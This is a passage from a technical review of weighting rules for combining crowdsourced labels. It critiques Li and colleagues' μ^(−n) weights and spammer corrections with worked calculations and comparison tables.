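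For large Φ the two bounds are far apart, with the lower one behaving roughly like exp(−2Φ), the fourth power of the upper one. The upper bound gives the right rate for a large crowd of people who are barely better than chance, and the lower bound does so for a single, almost perfect annotator. Two crowds with the same potential can therefore have quite different error rates.

Kontorovich and Avital give sharper bounds on the error when yes and no are equally likely. The error is at most half the product of 2√(p(1−p)) over all annotators, where p is each annotator's accuracy. It is at least that upper bound multiplied by exp(−½√Σw²), where the w are the log-odds weights.

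| Crowd | Φ | Upper bound from Φ | Sharper bounds | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.22 | 54% | 7.2% to 25.2% | 10% |
| 25 annotators at 0.7 | 4.24 | 12% | 0.7% to 5.7% | 1.7% |

The product is the more useful of the two results for planning a crowd. An annotator with an accuracy of 0.9 multiplies the bound by 0.6, and one with an accuracy of 0.7 multiplies it by 0.917, so in a large crowd one annotator at 0.9 is worth about six at 0.7.

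### Shared errors

All these figures assume that annotators make errors independently. Suppose the annotator with an accuracy of 0.9 votes alongside three with 0.7, but the three are one person with three accounts. The rule still gives them a combined weight of 2.54, so this person decides every vote and accuracy falls from the expected 91% to 70%. Giving the three accounts a single weight of 0.85 would raise accuracy to 90%.

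Partial overlap between voters also greatly reduces the benefit of a large crowd. *Odds Law* (2026) measures this effect by the number of independent voters whose vote share would vary as much as the crowd's. If every pair of votes has correlation γ, that number is n/(1+(n−1)γ) for n voters. With γ = 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

An exact correction for correlated errors exists but is impractical for crowds. *Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (1992) extends Chair and Varshney's rule to dependent sensors, using the correlations within every possible group of them. For 25 annotators, that means more than 33 million coefficients for each of the two possible answers. Shapley and Grofman suggest a simpler approximation, sorting voters into blocs that tend to err together, finding the best rule within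 each bloc, and treating the bloc as one voter with its own log-odds weight. This works well if the correlations between blocs are small.

### Accuracies estimated from a few gold questions

In practice the organiser has to estimate p, for instance from an annotator's score on gold questions. If the annotator gets k out of m right, the obvious estimate is k/m, which gives a weight of log(k/(m−k)). For a score of 5 out of 5 the weight is infinite, and the annotator would overrule everyone else on every question.

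Such scores are common. An annotator with an accuracy of 0.7 gets five out of five about one time in six, and a guesser does so one time in 32. In the crowd of five above, there is a 14% chance that at least one of the weaker annotators gets a perfect score and the best one doesn't. If two annotators with infinite weights disagree, the total is undefined.

Berend and Kontorovich's remedy is to add imaginary gold answers, α right and β wrong, to everyone's score:

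weight = log((α + k)/(β + m − k)).

They prove that this smoothed weight is the best possible if the annotators' accuracies follow a Beta distribution with parameters α and β. With α = β = 1, every accuracy from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand.

| Gold score | Unsmoothed weight | Smoothed weight (α = β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | −1.39 | −0.92 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 4 of 5 | 1.39 | 0.92 |
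| 5 of 5 | infinite | 1.79 |
| 16 of 20 | 1.39 | 1.22 |
| 20 of 20 | infinite | 3.04 |

After smoothing, two annotators who each scored 4 out of 5 can narrowly outvote one who scored 5 out of 5, with a combined weight of 1.83 against 1.79. An annotator who has answered no gold questions gets a weight of zero. An organiser who expects most people to be competent can choose a larger α, so newcomers start with a positive weight.

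A Beta distribution doesn't fit a crowd with spammers well, because the crowd consists of two distinct groups. If half the annotators guess and the other half have an accuracy of 0.8, someone who gets 5 out of 5 answers right has a 0.91 probability of not being a guesser. Their next answer is then right with probability 0.77, so their weight should be 1.23. The usual smoothing would give this person too much weight.

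Another option for very short tests is to use k/m − ½ as the weight. This keeps every weight finite but undervalues outstanding annotators. If one person is always right and two others are right slightly more than 75% of the time, the two can outvote the first, so the vote is wrong whenever both of them are, about one time in 16. Berend and Kontorovich conjecture that, even with known accuracies, this rule's error rate never exceeds that of the log-odds vote by more than 1/16.

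They compared the three kinds of weight in simulations with five annotators. When one annotator was almost perfect (0.9997), smoothing did best with very few gold questions, but the unsmoothed weights did best from about 13 onwards. An infinite weight was nearly correct for that annotator, so we can infer little about ordinary crowds from this result. When accuracies were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, smoothing did best at every test length, as the theorem guarantees, and the unsmoothed weights needed about 60 gold questions to do better than k/m − ½.

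Moderate errors in the weights may reduce accuracy only slightly, because they matter only if they change which groups of annotators can outvote the others. *Distributed Weighting of Experts* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2022) gives an example with five experts whose accuracies are 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and a judge who badly underestimates them as 0.52, 0.52, 0.52, 0.54 and 0.58. The resulting vote is right 89.8% of the time, compared with 90% with the correct weights and 82% with equal ones. However, this judge ranks the experts correctly, which a short gold test often fails to do. Even with 20 gold questions, the estimated weight of an annotator with an accuracy of 0.8 is typically off by about 0.56 from the correct 1.39. Twenty gold questions are also expensive if each annotator labels only a few real items. An organiser can estimate accuracy without them, from how annotators' answers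 agree.

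## Weighting anonymous annotators by how much they answered

An annotator who answers two or three questions and leaves gives the organiser almost no evidence of their own accuracy. Li and colleagues propose a weight that needs no such evidence. It depends only on n, the number of definitive answers the annotator gave, and on μ, the average accuracy of the whole crowd:

weight = μ^(−n).

With μ = 0.8, annotators who answer one, two or three questions get weights of 1.25, 1.56 and 1.95, respectively. The idea is that skilled people can answer more questions, so a full set of answers suggests a good annotator. The rule is easy to use, but the proof that it is optimal fails. Under the model's assumptions, a plain majority vote over the answers people chose to give does at least as well.

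The organiser still has to estimate μ, and Li and colleagues offer two ways. One is to add gold questions, work out the share of right answers for each annotator who attempted any, and average the shares. The other is to treat the plain majority answers to the real questions as correct and measure how often annotators agree with them. In a simulation with three real questions per annotator, the first method needed about ten gold questions to do slightly better than the second, so Li and colleagues recommend the second in practice.

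### From breeds to separate questions

Li and colleagues start with a vote on classes, such as breeds of dog. Three yes/no answers identify exactly one of eight breeds, and each skipped question doubles the number of breeds that fit. Every breed that fits an annotator's answers gets that annotator's full weight, and the breed with the largest total wins. Someone who answers "large" and "long nose" but skips the ears adds 1.56 to the totals of two breeds.

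Their Proposition 1 asserts that this is equivalent to a separate weighted vote on each question. It isn't always. Suppose seven annotators answer all three questions:

| Number of annotators | Large? | Long nose? | Drop ears? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | no | yes |

In the vote on breeds, yes-yes-yes wins with three votes, against two for each of two other breeds. If the annotators vote on each question separately, "no" wins the first question 4–3 and the result is no-yes-yes. The proof doesn't account for annotators who disagree about the breed but agree on one of the questions. This matters because Li and colleagues derive their weights for the vote on breeds, while their accuracy formulas all describe separate votes.

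### The derivation

They wanted to minimise the chance of choosing the wrong class but found no usable formula for it. Instead, they maximise the average weight the correct class receives, while keeping the average total weight of all classes fixed.

Let P(n) be the chance that an annotator answers n of the N questions, and w(n) the weight of their answers. The annotator supports the correct class only if all n answers are right, which has probability μ^n, and supports 2^(N−n) classes altogether. Per annotator, this gives

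- weight on the correct class = Σ w(n) μ^n P(n)
- weight on all classes = Σ w(n) 2^(N−n) P(n).

Li and colleagues apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the first sum:

Σ w(n) μ^n P(n) ≤ √( Σ (w(n) μ^n)² P(n) ).

The two sides are equal when w(n) μ^n is the same for every n, so w(n) is proportional to μ^(−n). They take this to be the maximum and scale all the weights to satisfy the constraint.

However, the right-hand side also contains the weights, so it isn't a fixed upper bound. The inequality only guarantees that the average of some numbers is never more than the square root of their average square. The two are equal for 3 and 3, where both are 3. The numbers 1 and 9 have a larger average, 5, even though it is below the square root of their average square, which is about 6.4.

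The true maximum is easy to find because both sums are linear in the weights. On average, people who answered n questions give a share μ^n / 2^(N−n) of their weight to the correct class. Each further answer multiplies this share by 2μ, which is more than 1 if people do better than chance. The objective is therefore highest when people who answered every question get all the weight.

That would be a poor way to run a vote, because with m = 0.5 and N = 3 it would ignore seven annotators in eight. The last column below compares the squared signal relative to noise, which determines how accurate a large crowd is on each question.

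| Weights (m = 0.5, μ = 0.75, N = 3) | Share of weight on the correct class | Effective crowd size |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 19.8% | 100% |
| μ^(−n) | 21.6% | 96% |
| Only people who answered everything | 42.2% | 25% |

The objective ranks the three rules in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy.

The derivation also raises the weight with n for a reason unrelated to skill. A longer set of answers is less likely to be entirely right, and the formula compensates for this. Li and colleagues argue that people who answer more are probably better, but their model draws accuracy and skipping independently, so n carries no information about accuracy in the model.

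### What the simulations compared

In the main simulations, 20 annotators sort objects into eight classes by answering three questions. One fixes the accuracy of definitive answers at 0.8 and varies the skip rate, and another fixes the skip rate at 0.5 and varies the accuracy. The μ^(−n) rule does much better than majority voting in both. Further simulations vary the number of annotators and let skip rates and accuracies differ between people, and the results are similar.

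Li and colleagues compare their weighted vote, in which people may skip, with a majority vote in which everyone must answer, so either the option to skip or the weights could explain the difference. They note that their weighted vote becomes a majority vote when every weight is 1, but they never try those weights on the answers of people who may skip.

The later papers repeat the comparison. *Does Confidence Reporting from the Crowd Benefit Crowdsourcing Performance?* uses forced majority voting as its baseline, and so do Geng and colleagues, who add two variants of the group's own rule. Li and Varshney explain the choice by saying that existing weighted methods need information about individuals, which an anonymous crowd doesn't provide. That rules out log-odds weights but not equal weights, which need neither information about individuals nor μ.

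Nobody seems to have published a test of the missing comparison. The figures below were newly calculated for the first simulation, which has 20 annotators, eight classes and an accuracy of 0.8. They give the chance of choosing the right class when the organiser holds a separate vote on each question and breaks ties with a coin toss.

| Skip rate m | Forced answers, equal weights | Skips allowed, equal weights | Skips allowed, μ^(−n) |
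|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 96.5% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| 0.5 | 76.0% | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| 0.8 | 34.7% | 71.0% | 71.0% |

All of the improvement comes from letting annotators skip questions. With three questions, the weights vary so little that they rarely change which label wins.

### Why equal weights do at least as well

If every definitive answer is right with probability μ, regardless of how many other questions the annotator answered, then every answer has the same log-odds weight, log(μ/(1−μ)). Equal weights are then optimal for a crowd of any size, under the same conditions that make log-odds weights optimal in general. *A Streaming Algorithm for Crowdsourced Data Classification* (2016) proves that log-odds weights remain optimal when annotators leave some questions unanswered.

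The large-crowd formula of Li and colleagues leads to the same conclusion, and also gives the size of the loss. In that formula, accuracy depends on the number of annotators and on each one's squared signal relative to noise, which is

(1−m)(2μ−1)² × g^(N−1), where g = (1−(1−μ)m)² / (1−(1−μ²)m).

The first part is the value for a single question, and g is the effect of each additional question through the weights. To see why g is never above 1, let Z be 1 if the annotator answers one of the other questions and μ if they skip it. Up to a constant, the annotator's weight is the product of these Z values. The average of Z is 1−(1−μ)m, and the average of Z² is 1−(1−μ²)m, so g is the square of the average divided by the average of the squares. This ratio is at most 1 by Jensen's inequality, since a variance can't be negative.

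With equal weights, Z is always 1 and so is g. With μ^(−n), g equals 1 only if people answer everything, skip everything or never make a mistake. (Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to signal and noise, rather than to the weight on the correct class, would have led straight to equal weights.)

For m = 0.5, μ = 0.75 and N = 3, g is 0.98 and its square is 0.96, so using these weights is equivalent to losing about 4% of the annotators. An organiser who uses them with 25 annotators does about as well as one who uses equal weights with 24. The loss grows with the number of questions, as this table for m = 0.5 shows.

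| Questions per annotator | Effective crowd size, μ = 0.6 | μ = 0.75 | μ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89% | 96% | 99% |
| 10 | 58% | 83% | 98% |
| 20 | 32% | 68% | 95% |

With 20 questions and μ = 0.75, someone who answers all of them has more than 200 times the weight of someone who answers one, although their answers are equally reliable under the model's assumptions.

*Does Confidence Reporting from the Crowd Benefit Crowdsourcing Performance?* gives a five-question example in which the chance of choosing the right class falls from 89% to 80% when the organiser estimates μ as 0.5 instead of its true value of 0.8. The formula shows that unequal weights cause this drop, because an estimate of 0.5 doubles an annotator's weight with each answer. The paper attributes the drop to the error in the estimate, but too high an estimate makes the weights more equal and improves the vote, and an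 estimate of 1 makes them exactly equal. With 20 annotators and a skip rate of 0.5, which match the paper's other settings, equal weights would be right about 90% of the time.

Equal weights are also hard to beat on real data. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) compared five weighted methods with two unweighted ones on simple labelling tasks and found no statistically significant difference except on one task, where annotators are thought to vary more in ability. The weighted methods weight people by estimated quality rather than by n, so this doesn't test μ^(−n). The paper concludes that weights help most when accuracy varies a lot and there are enough items to estimate it. On more complex annotation tasks, its preferred weighted method did better in all but two comparisons.

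### Can more skipping make a crowd better?

Li and colleagues also report that a crowd can become more accurate when its members skip more questions, if each member receives enough of them. They suggest that asking more questions makes people differ more in how many they leave blank, and that the weights extract information from these differences.

The paper's printed conditions for when more skipping helps are wrong, because the derivative behind them has a sign error. Under those conditions, more skipping helps whenever m is below 1/(1+μ) and N is above a certain limit. That limit is negative for such m, so every N would satisfy it and more skipping would help even with three questions. But in the paper's simulation with three questions, accuracy falls as the skip rate rises.

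With the sign corrected, g falls until m reaches 1/(1+μ) and then rises back towards 1. More skipping can therefore help only when m is above that point and the rise in g outweighs the loss of answers. For μ = 0.75, that point is 0.57, and a benefit requires at least 105 questions per annotator, with annotators skipping about four in five of them.

The explanation is also different. Only the differences between annotators' numbers of answers, n, matter to the weights. When people skip nearly everything, those differences shrink, so the weights become more equal and do less damage. If the weights are equal from the start, g is always 1 and each additional skip of this kind only loses an answer.

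### Ratings of confidence

The companion paper on confidence reporting, which advises organisers not to ask for confidence ratings, derives the same weight from the same objective. In that paper, each annotator who answers also reports one of L confidence levels, which divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals. The paper calls μ^(−n) "universally optimal" whether or not annotators report confidence.

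The derivation first makes an annotator's weight inversely proportional to the chance that all their answers are right, given their ratings. The next line removes the ratings by replacing this chance with μ^n, the average for the whole crowd. If the ratings had stayed, more confident annotators would have received *less* weight than less confident ones who answered the same number of questions, which is another sign that the objective is unsuitable.

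The paper still uses the ratings to estimate μ, but the estimates are poor. The method replaces each rating with the midpoint of its interval, so with four levels the top rating counts as 0.875. When μ is 0.9 or more, nearly everyone chooses the top level and the estimate stays at 0.875. Even with eight levels, the estimates were worse than those from gold questions or the majority-based method, and the paper argues that people can't reliably distinguish more than about seven levels.

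According to the paper, log-odds weights would be best if people could report their confidence exactly. But rough ratings can improve the weights too. If people's chances of being right are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, and they rate their confidence honestly, they use only two of the four levels, with average accuracies of 62.5% and 87.5%. Weighting answers by level then improves a large crowd's vote about as much as adding 25% more annotators. Using exact confidence would be equivalent to adding about 33% more. Two rough categories give three quarters of the possible benefit, as long as each *answer* has its own weight.

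Meyen, Göppert and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*, explain why the benefit varies. People with the same overall accuracy can differ in how well they know which of their answers are right. Someone who is 70% accurate might be 70% sure of every answer, in which case the ratings add nothing, or might be certain of 40% of their answers and guess the rest. Meyen and colleagues prove that groups that combine answers optimally are most accurate when each member is either certain or guessing, and least accurate when each member is equally sure of every answer.

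Experiments mostly support using confidence ratings. In the visual-search tests in *Group Augmentation in Realistic Visual-Search Decisions via a Hybrid Brain-Computer Interface*, votes weighted by reported confidence were never worse than a plain majority, and were significantly better for groups of two and of four to eight. In *Design and evaluation of crowdsourcing platforms based on users' confidence judgments*, Nili Ahmadabadi, Haghifam and colleagues (2024) asked people to guess the gender of tweet authors. Their system reduced errors by using both reported confidence and each person's measured ability to judge their own answers, though they found an advantage only for certain kinds of crowd. Because the system also used that ability to select people, the experiment is weaker evidence for the weights alone.

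Confidence ratings are less useful when they predict accuracy poorly. In *Wisdom of crowds and collective decision-making in a survival situation*, people ranked items for a survival exercise, and weighting their rankings by confidence did not improve the result. An organiser can easily check how well confidence predicts accuracy by comparing accuracy on gold questions at each level of confidence. The simulations in the companion paper don't justify leaving confidence out.

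### When the number of answers is informative

Weighting annotators by n makes sense if those who answer more are also more accurate. Suppose half the annotators are experts, who skip 20% of questions and are right 90% of the time when they answer. The other half are novices, who skip 80% and are right 60% of the time when they answer. An annotator who answers all three questions is then almost certainly an expert.

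| Questions answered | Average accuracy | Log-odds weight, relative to n = 1 | μ^(−n), relative to n = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 84% | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 90% | 3.2 | 1.8 |

Here the weight μ^(−n) changes with n in the right direction, but by too little. The correct weight for each n is the log-odds that an annotator with that n answers correctly, which depends on the crowd and isn't a fixed power of μ. An organiser can estimate this weight by pooling the gold answers of everyone with the same n. If a hundred people each see three gold questions, their answers give too little evidence to judge any individual, but enough to compare a few groups.

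People who answer more questions can also be less accurate. Suppose two people have the same knowledge, and their confidence is spread evenly between 50% and 100%. One answers when at least 60% sure, and so answers 80% of the questions with an accuracy of 80%. The other answers only when at least 90% sure, and so answers 20% of the questions with an accuracy of 95%. The more cautious person's answers should get about twice the weight, but μ^(−n) will usually give them less.

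Evidence from outside crowdsourced labelling is mixed. *Accounting for careless and insufficient effort responding in large-scale survey data* used the time people spent on each screen to estimate the probability that they were answering carelessly. This probability averaged 2% for people who completed a set of questions and 8% for those who left some out, so answering more questions is a mildly good sign in such a survey. In the experiment in *Majority rule can help solve difficult tasks*, by contrast, people could leave a group vote to serve their own interests. More confident people were more likely to leave, as were more competent people, to a lesser degree. Neither setting is close enough to paid labelling to justify a weighting rule, and the crowd data on skipping described earlier do not include accuracy and skip rates for the same individuals.

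Without evidence from the crowd at hand, equal weights are safer. They are also less vulnerable to spammers who answer everything without looking, because μ^(−n) gives those spammers the largest weight.

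## Correcting the weights for annotators who guess at everything

An organiser whose weights favour spammers who answer every question can ignore the problem, discard every completely filled answer sheet, or keep those sheets and give them less weight. Giving them less weight works best, and the right multiplier is roughly the share of full sheets that come from honest annotators. Li and Varshney's correction reduces their weight far too little and does about as well as an equal-weight vote.

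The running example is a crowd like the one Li and Varshney simulated. Of its W = 50 annotators, M_A = 7 guess at all N = 3 questions, M_0 = 7 skip everything, and the other H = 36 are honest. The honest annotators skip half the questions (m = 0.5), and three quarters of their definitive answers are right (μ = 0.75).

### How the guessers gain influence

Each question receives 7 guesses and, on average, 18 honest answers, so guesses make up 28% of an equal-weight vote. Guessers answer every question, so under μ^(−n) each guess has a weight of 2.37, while the average honest answer has a weight of 1.81. The guesses then make up 34% of the total weight and cause about 39% of the random variation in the result.

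Longer sheets make this much worse. With ten questions per annotator, someone who answers all ten has 13 times the weight of someone who answers one. The crowd is then right about a single question only 82% of the time, compared with 97% under equal weights.

Li and Varshney saw the same effect when they increased the number of spammers in their simulation. With few spammers, μ^(−n) did better than a majority vote in which everyone had to answer, but with many it did worse.

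### Keeping or discarding full sheets

Li and colleagues considered two ways to deal with what they call "greedy" annotators. The *oblivious strategy* keeps the μ^(−n) weights and makes no correction. The *expurgation strategy* discards every fully answered sheet, including those from honest annotators who knew all the answers. Discarding a sheet affects only the vote, so these honest annotators still get paid.

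For an equal-weight vote there is a simple test of which is better. Let A be the average number of honest answers to a question, and c the share of those answers that come from full sheets. The squared signal relative to noise is then proportional to

- A²/(A + M_A) if the organiser keeps the full sheets
- A(1−c) if the organiser discards them.

Discarding is better when M_A/(A + M_A) is greater than c, that is, when the share of all answers that are guesses is larger than the share of honest answers that come from full sheets. If every honest annotator skips each question independently with probability m, then c = (1−m)^(N−1). In the example, c is 25% and guesses are 28% of the answers, so discarding is slightly better. It would be worse with fewer than six spammers who answer every question.

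| Skip rate m | Honest answers lost, N = 3 | N = 6 | N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 3% | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 64% | 33% | 13% |
| 0.05 | 90% | 77% | 63% |

Discarding everyone who answers every question therefore loses little good data when honest people skip often and the sheets are long, but it loses most of the good data when they rarely skip. The freelancers in Totakura and colleagues' field study skipped only 3% to 8% of the texts, so on short sheets almost everyone would have looked like a spammer.

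Li and colleagues proposed switching between their two strategies according to the estimated share of answer-all spammers. In their simulation with 15 annotators and three questions, the threshold was 0.3369, so the organiser should discard fully answered sheets when the estimated share is higher than that. The threshold rises as honest annotators skip fewer questions and become more accurate.

The switching rule also relies on an unsuitable comparison. It picks the strategy that puts the larger share of the total weight on the correct class, the same objective that led to μ^(−n). A full sheet puts all its weight on one class, so this objective favours keeping full sheets even when they are mostly noise. For a large crowd with m = 0.5 and μ = 0.75, the signal-to-noise comparison implies that an organiser who uses μ^(−n) should start discarding full sheets when about 8% of the crowd are spammers.

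Li and colleagues nevertheless report that their two simulated accuracy curves crossed very near 34%. One possible reason is that honest annotators differed in how often they skipped. If their skip rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a quarter of them answer all three questions instead of an eighth. Discarding everyone who answers all three then removes more honest annotators, and the calculated crossing moves up to about 26%. Because the threshold depends on the crowd, it is safer for an organiser to calculate it for their own annotators than to copy the 34%.

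(The weights for the sheets that remain are also uncertain. Li and colleagues' derivation gives an annotator with two answers 1.23 times the weight of one with a single answer, while Geng and colleagues keep μ^(−n), which makes it 1.33. Both figures come from the same inequality, applied to the same sum split up in two different ways.)

### The published correction

Li and Varshney's corrected weight keeps all the sheets but reduces the weight of the full ones:

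- weight = 1/(H·μ^n) if n is less than N
- weight = 1/(H·μ^N + M_A/(2^N(1−m)^N)) if n = N.

The number of skip-all spammers doesn't appear in the formula because they have no answers to weight. In the example, the second line gives a full sheet a weight of 1/(15.19 + 7), and an annotator with one answer gets 1/27. A full sheet has 1.22 times the weight of a single answer, down from 1.78 under μ^(−n). The correction changes the weights in the right direction, but it still gives full sheets, which mostly come from guessers, more weight than answers that can only come from honest people.

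The derivation explains why. It again maximises the average weight on the correct class, now counting the spammers, each of whom gets all N answers right by luck with probability 1/2^N. The same faulty use of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then makes the weight for each n inversely proportional to

(expected number of annotators who give n answers, all of them right) / (chance that an honest annotator gives n answers).

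The weight falls because spammers increase the number of full sheets that are entirely right, even if only by 7/8 of a sheet on average, and not because their accuracy is poor.

If seven experts who answer every question correctly replaced the seven spammers, they would add seven entirely correct sheets instead of an expected 7/8 of one. The formula would then cut the weight of a full sheet to 0.38 times that of a single answer. But the log-odds weight would be about 2.02 times the normal one, since 90% of the answers on full sheets would be right. The formula therefore reduces the weight of full sheets more when they come from experts than when they come from guessers.

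The correction also works less well on longer sheets. With ten questions and the same crowd, only 0.04 honest annotators on average would answer everything, so a full sheet is almost certainly spam. The correction still gives that sheet three times the weight of a single answer, about as much as an honest annotator gets for answering five questions.

### Estimating the number of spammers

The organiser doesn't know any of the quantities in these formulas. Li and Varshney estimate them from the answer sheets in four steps, and Geng and colleagues follow the same procedure.

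1. Mix G gold questions in with the N real ones, so that everyone receives L = N + G questions. Set aside the sheets that are completely full or completely blank.
2. Estimate μ from the remaining sheets, either from the gold questions or from how often people agree with the majority answer.
3. Estimate m as the share of questions skipped on the remaining sheets.
4. Count the full and the blank sheets, and find the values of M_A and M_0 that make these two counts most probable.

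The second step, estimating μ, needs the least care. In the simulations in *Does Confidence Reporting from the Crowd Benefit Crowdsourcing Performance?*, which had no spammers, different estimation methods led to almost the same final accuracy.

The fourth step rests on two expected values:

expected full sheets = M_A + H(1−m)^L, expected blank sheets = M_0 + H·m^L.

With three gold questions added to the three real ones, L is 6, and an honest annotator with m = 0.5 has a one-in-64 chance of answering every question and the same chance of answering none. If eight of the 50 sheets are full and eight are blank, solving the two equations gives about 7.5 spammers of each type. The maximum-likelihood method gives 8, because when fewer than one honest full sheet is expected, the most probable number is zero. In this setting, the method therefore usually counts every full sheet as spam.

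Geng and colleagues tested the estimates on 130 combinations of M_A and M_0. In their table, both numbers are exactly right in 51 combinations, and one of the numbers is off by 2 or 3 in 12 others, although they write that most pairs were estimated exactly and that the errors were at most 1. In one case, 13 answer-all and 3 skip-all spammers were estimated as 13 and 6. The estimate of M_A is never too low, as one would expect if the method sometimes counts an honest annotator who answered every question as a spammer.

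The third step causes larger errors when people skip less. Setting aside the full sheets removes the honest annotators who skipped nothing, so the rest appear to skip more than the crowd really does. If the true skip rate is 0.2 and the other numbers stay the same, the remaining sheets show a skip rate of 0.27. At that rate, the organiser expects 15% of honest annotators to answer all six questions, but 26% do, so the estimate of M_A is about 12 instead of 7.

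Li and colleagues had already pointed out this problem in the earlier paper, where they estimated m and the share of spammers together from the whole distribution of answer counts. (That method also ran high in their test, giving 0.26 when the true share was 0.2.) The later papers went back to the simple ratio. An organiser who wants to keep it can correct it by finding the m for which

(m − m^L) / (1 − m^L − (1−m)^L)

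equals the skip rate on the remaining sheets. The left-hand side is the skip rate to expect once the full and blank sheets are gone.

No such formula helps if honest people differ widely in how often they skip. If their skip rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, one honest annotator in seven answers all six questions and another one in seven answers none. The procedure would then count about 12 spammers of each type instead of 7. It can't distinguish a guesser from an expert who never needs to skip, because it uses only the number of answers each person gave.

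### What a full sheet deserves

If the organiser knows only n, the best weight for an annotator's answers is the log-odds that an answer from someone with that n is right. For any n below N the annotator must be honest under the model's assumptions, so the accuracy is μ and the weight is log(μ/(1−μ)). Full sheets come from two groups. On average H(1−m)^N of them are honest, with accuracy μ, and M_A are spam, with accuracy one half. The accuracy of an answer on a full sheet is therefore

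a = (H(1−m)^N·μ + M_A/2) / (H(1−m)^N + M_A),

and its weight is log(a/(1−a)).

In the example, 4.5 honest annotators and 7 spammers answer everything, so a = (3.375 + 3.5)/11.5, or about 0.60. Answers on their sheets get a weight of 0.40, compared with 1.10 for answers on other sheets.

| Questions answered (n) | μ^(−n) | Corrected weight | Bayes weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1 |
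| 3 | 1.78 | 1.22 | 0.36 |

*All weights are relative to the weight for n = 1.*

The Bayes weight is close to the share of full sheets that come from honest annotators, which here is 4.5/11.5 = 0.39. This approximation holds for any crowd whose accuracy isn't extreme. With the same numbers of people, the relative weight is 0.38 if μ is 0.65 and 0.30 if μ is 0.9. An organiser can therefore use this share as the weight without estimating μ.

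The estimate of M_A doesn't have to be precise either. In this crowd, any relative weight between 0.2 and 0.6 gives the right answer to all three questions about 94% of the time. If the organiser estimates M_A as 4 or 10 instead of 7, and adjusts H to match, the weight becomes 0.55 or 0.29. So errors of 2 or 3, like those in Geng and colleagues' table, are nearly harmless here, though they look bad compared with the claim in the text.

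Counting answers to the three gold questions as well would further improve on the published weights, in which n covers only the three real questions. Someone who answered all the real questions but skipped a gold one can't be an answer-all spammer. About 0.6 honest annotators are expected to answer all six questions, compared with 7 spammers, so discarding just those sheets removes every spammer and only 3% of the honest answers.

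This rule relies on spammers answering every question. A spammer who knows about it can skip one question at random and receive full weight, which is a reason not to publish it. The bonus for skipping, by contrast, still works when people know about it.

### Comparing the rules on the same crowd

The figures below are new calculations of the chance that all three questions come out right with the 50 annotators. Each figure is the cube of a normal approximation for one question. In the first column, every honest annotator has a skip rate of 0.5. In the second, their individual skip rates are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8.

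| Rule | Same skip rate | Personal skip rates |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answers, simple majority | 74% | 74% |
| μ^(−n), spammers ignored | 87% | 88% |
| Corrected weight | 91% | 91% |
| Equal weights on definitive answers | 91% | 91% |
| Full sheets discarded, equal weights for the rest | 92% | 90% |
| Bayes weight | 94% | 94% |
| Sheets full across all six questions discarded, equal weights for the rest | 96% | 95% |

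The first row assumes that all 14 spammers guess when nobody may skip. If the skip-all spammers stayed silent, the figure in that row would be 78%. Without any spammers, the 36 honest annotators would reach about 97% with equal weights, so the last rule recovers nearly everything lost to the guessers.

The correction improves on μ^(−n) by about four percentage points, but equal weights give the same improvement without needing estimates of μ, m or M_A. The gap between equal weights and discarding is small, and which one does better depends on the column, so neither is clearly better for a crowd like this one.

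The published simulations with spammers also don't test equal weighting when annotators may skip questions. Geng and colleagues report that the corrected weights do best and that majority voting with no skipping allowed usually does worst. Discarding every answer sheet with no skips gives very similar results to making no correction for spammers.

They rank the corrected weight above discarding, which agrees with the second column of the table but not the first. Their simulated skip rates ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, so differences in personal skip rates could explain the ranking. But the small errors in their estimates of M_A fit the first column better. With personal skip rates in that range, about one honest annotator in 20 would answer all six questions, and the estimates would often be too high by about two when there are few spammers.

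Their large-crowd formula can't settle the matter because it counts honest annotators' full sheets twice. One sum is meant to cover only honest annotators who answered some but not all of the questions, but its closed form also includes those who answered every question. The formula then adds the full sheets again with their corrected weight. For the crowd in the table, the printed formula predicts 96% for the corrected weight instead of 91%, which would wrongly put it ahead of the Bayes weight.

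Geng and colleagues also give opposite accounts of when discarding is better than ignoring the spammers. In the experiment that varies the number of spammers, they write that discarding is better when there are few. In the experiment that varies crowd size, they write that it is better when spammers make up a large share. Only the second account agrees with the switching rule and the calculations here.

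### Tests on real crowds

All the evidence for the corrected weight, the switching threshold and the Bayes weight comes from simulation or calculation. The spammers and honest annotators in these tests behave exactly as the model assumes. Shah and Zhou ran trials with a real crowd that could skip questions, but they combined the answers by plain majority, so their results can't show which weights are best.

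The general idea of removing annotators before the vote has better evidence. Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman tested it on five real sets of crowd labels in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (2017). They removed up to ten annotators from each set, then combined the remaining labels with six methods, including a simple majority. Accuracy improved by 9.8% on average.

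They chose which annotators to remove based on disagreement, not the number of answers. In the simpler of their two scoring methods, annotators who give the same answer to a disputed question split a penalty of 1. If five people say yes and two say no, each person who said yes receives a penalty of 0.2 and each who said no receives 0.5. An annotator's score is their average penalty over all their questions, so a high score means they are often in a small minority. An expert who answers every question correctly would usually keep a low score, but a rule that removes anyone who answers every question would remove that expert.

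Jagabathula and colleagues also prove that removing everyone who has only said yes, as a way to catch annotators who say yes to everything, can misjudge almost everyone. Honest people who see only a few items, most of which really are a yes, will often answer yes to all of them. Discarding sheets with no skipped items has the same weakness in a crowd that rarely skips. In both cases the organiser needs to look at which answers people gave and how they compare with everyone else's.

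## Estimating each annotator's reliability from the answers themselves

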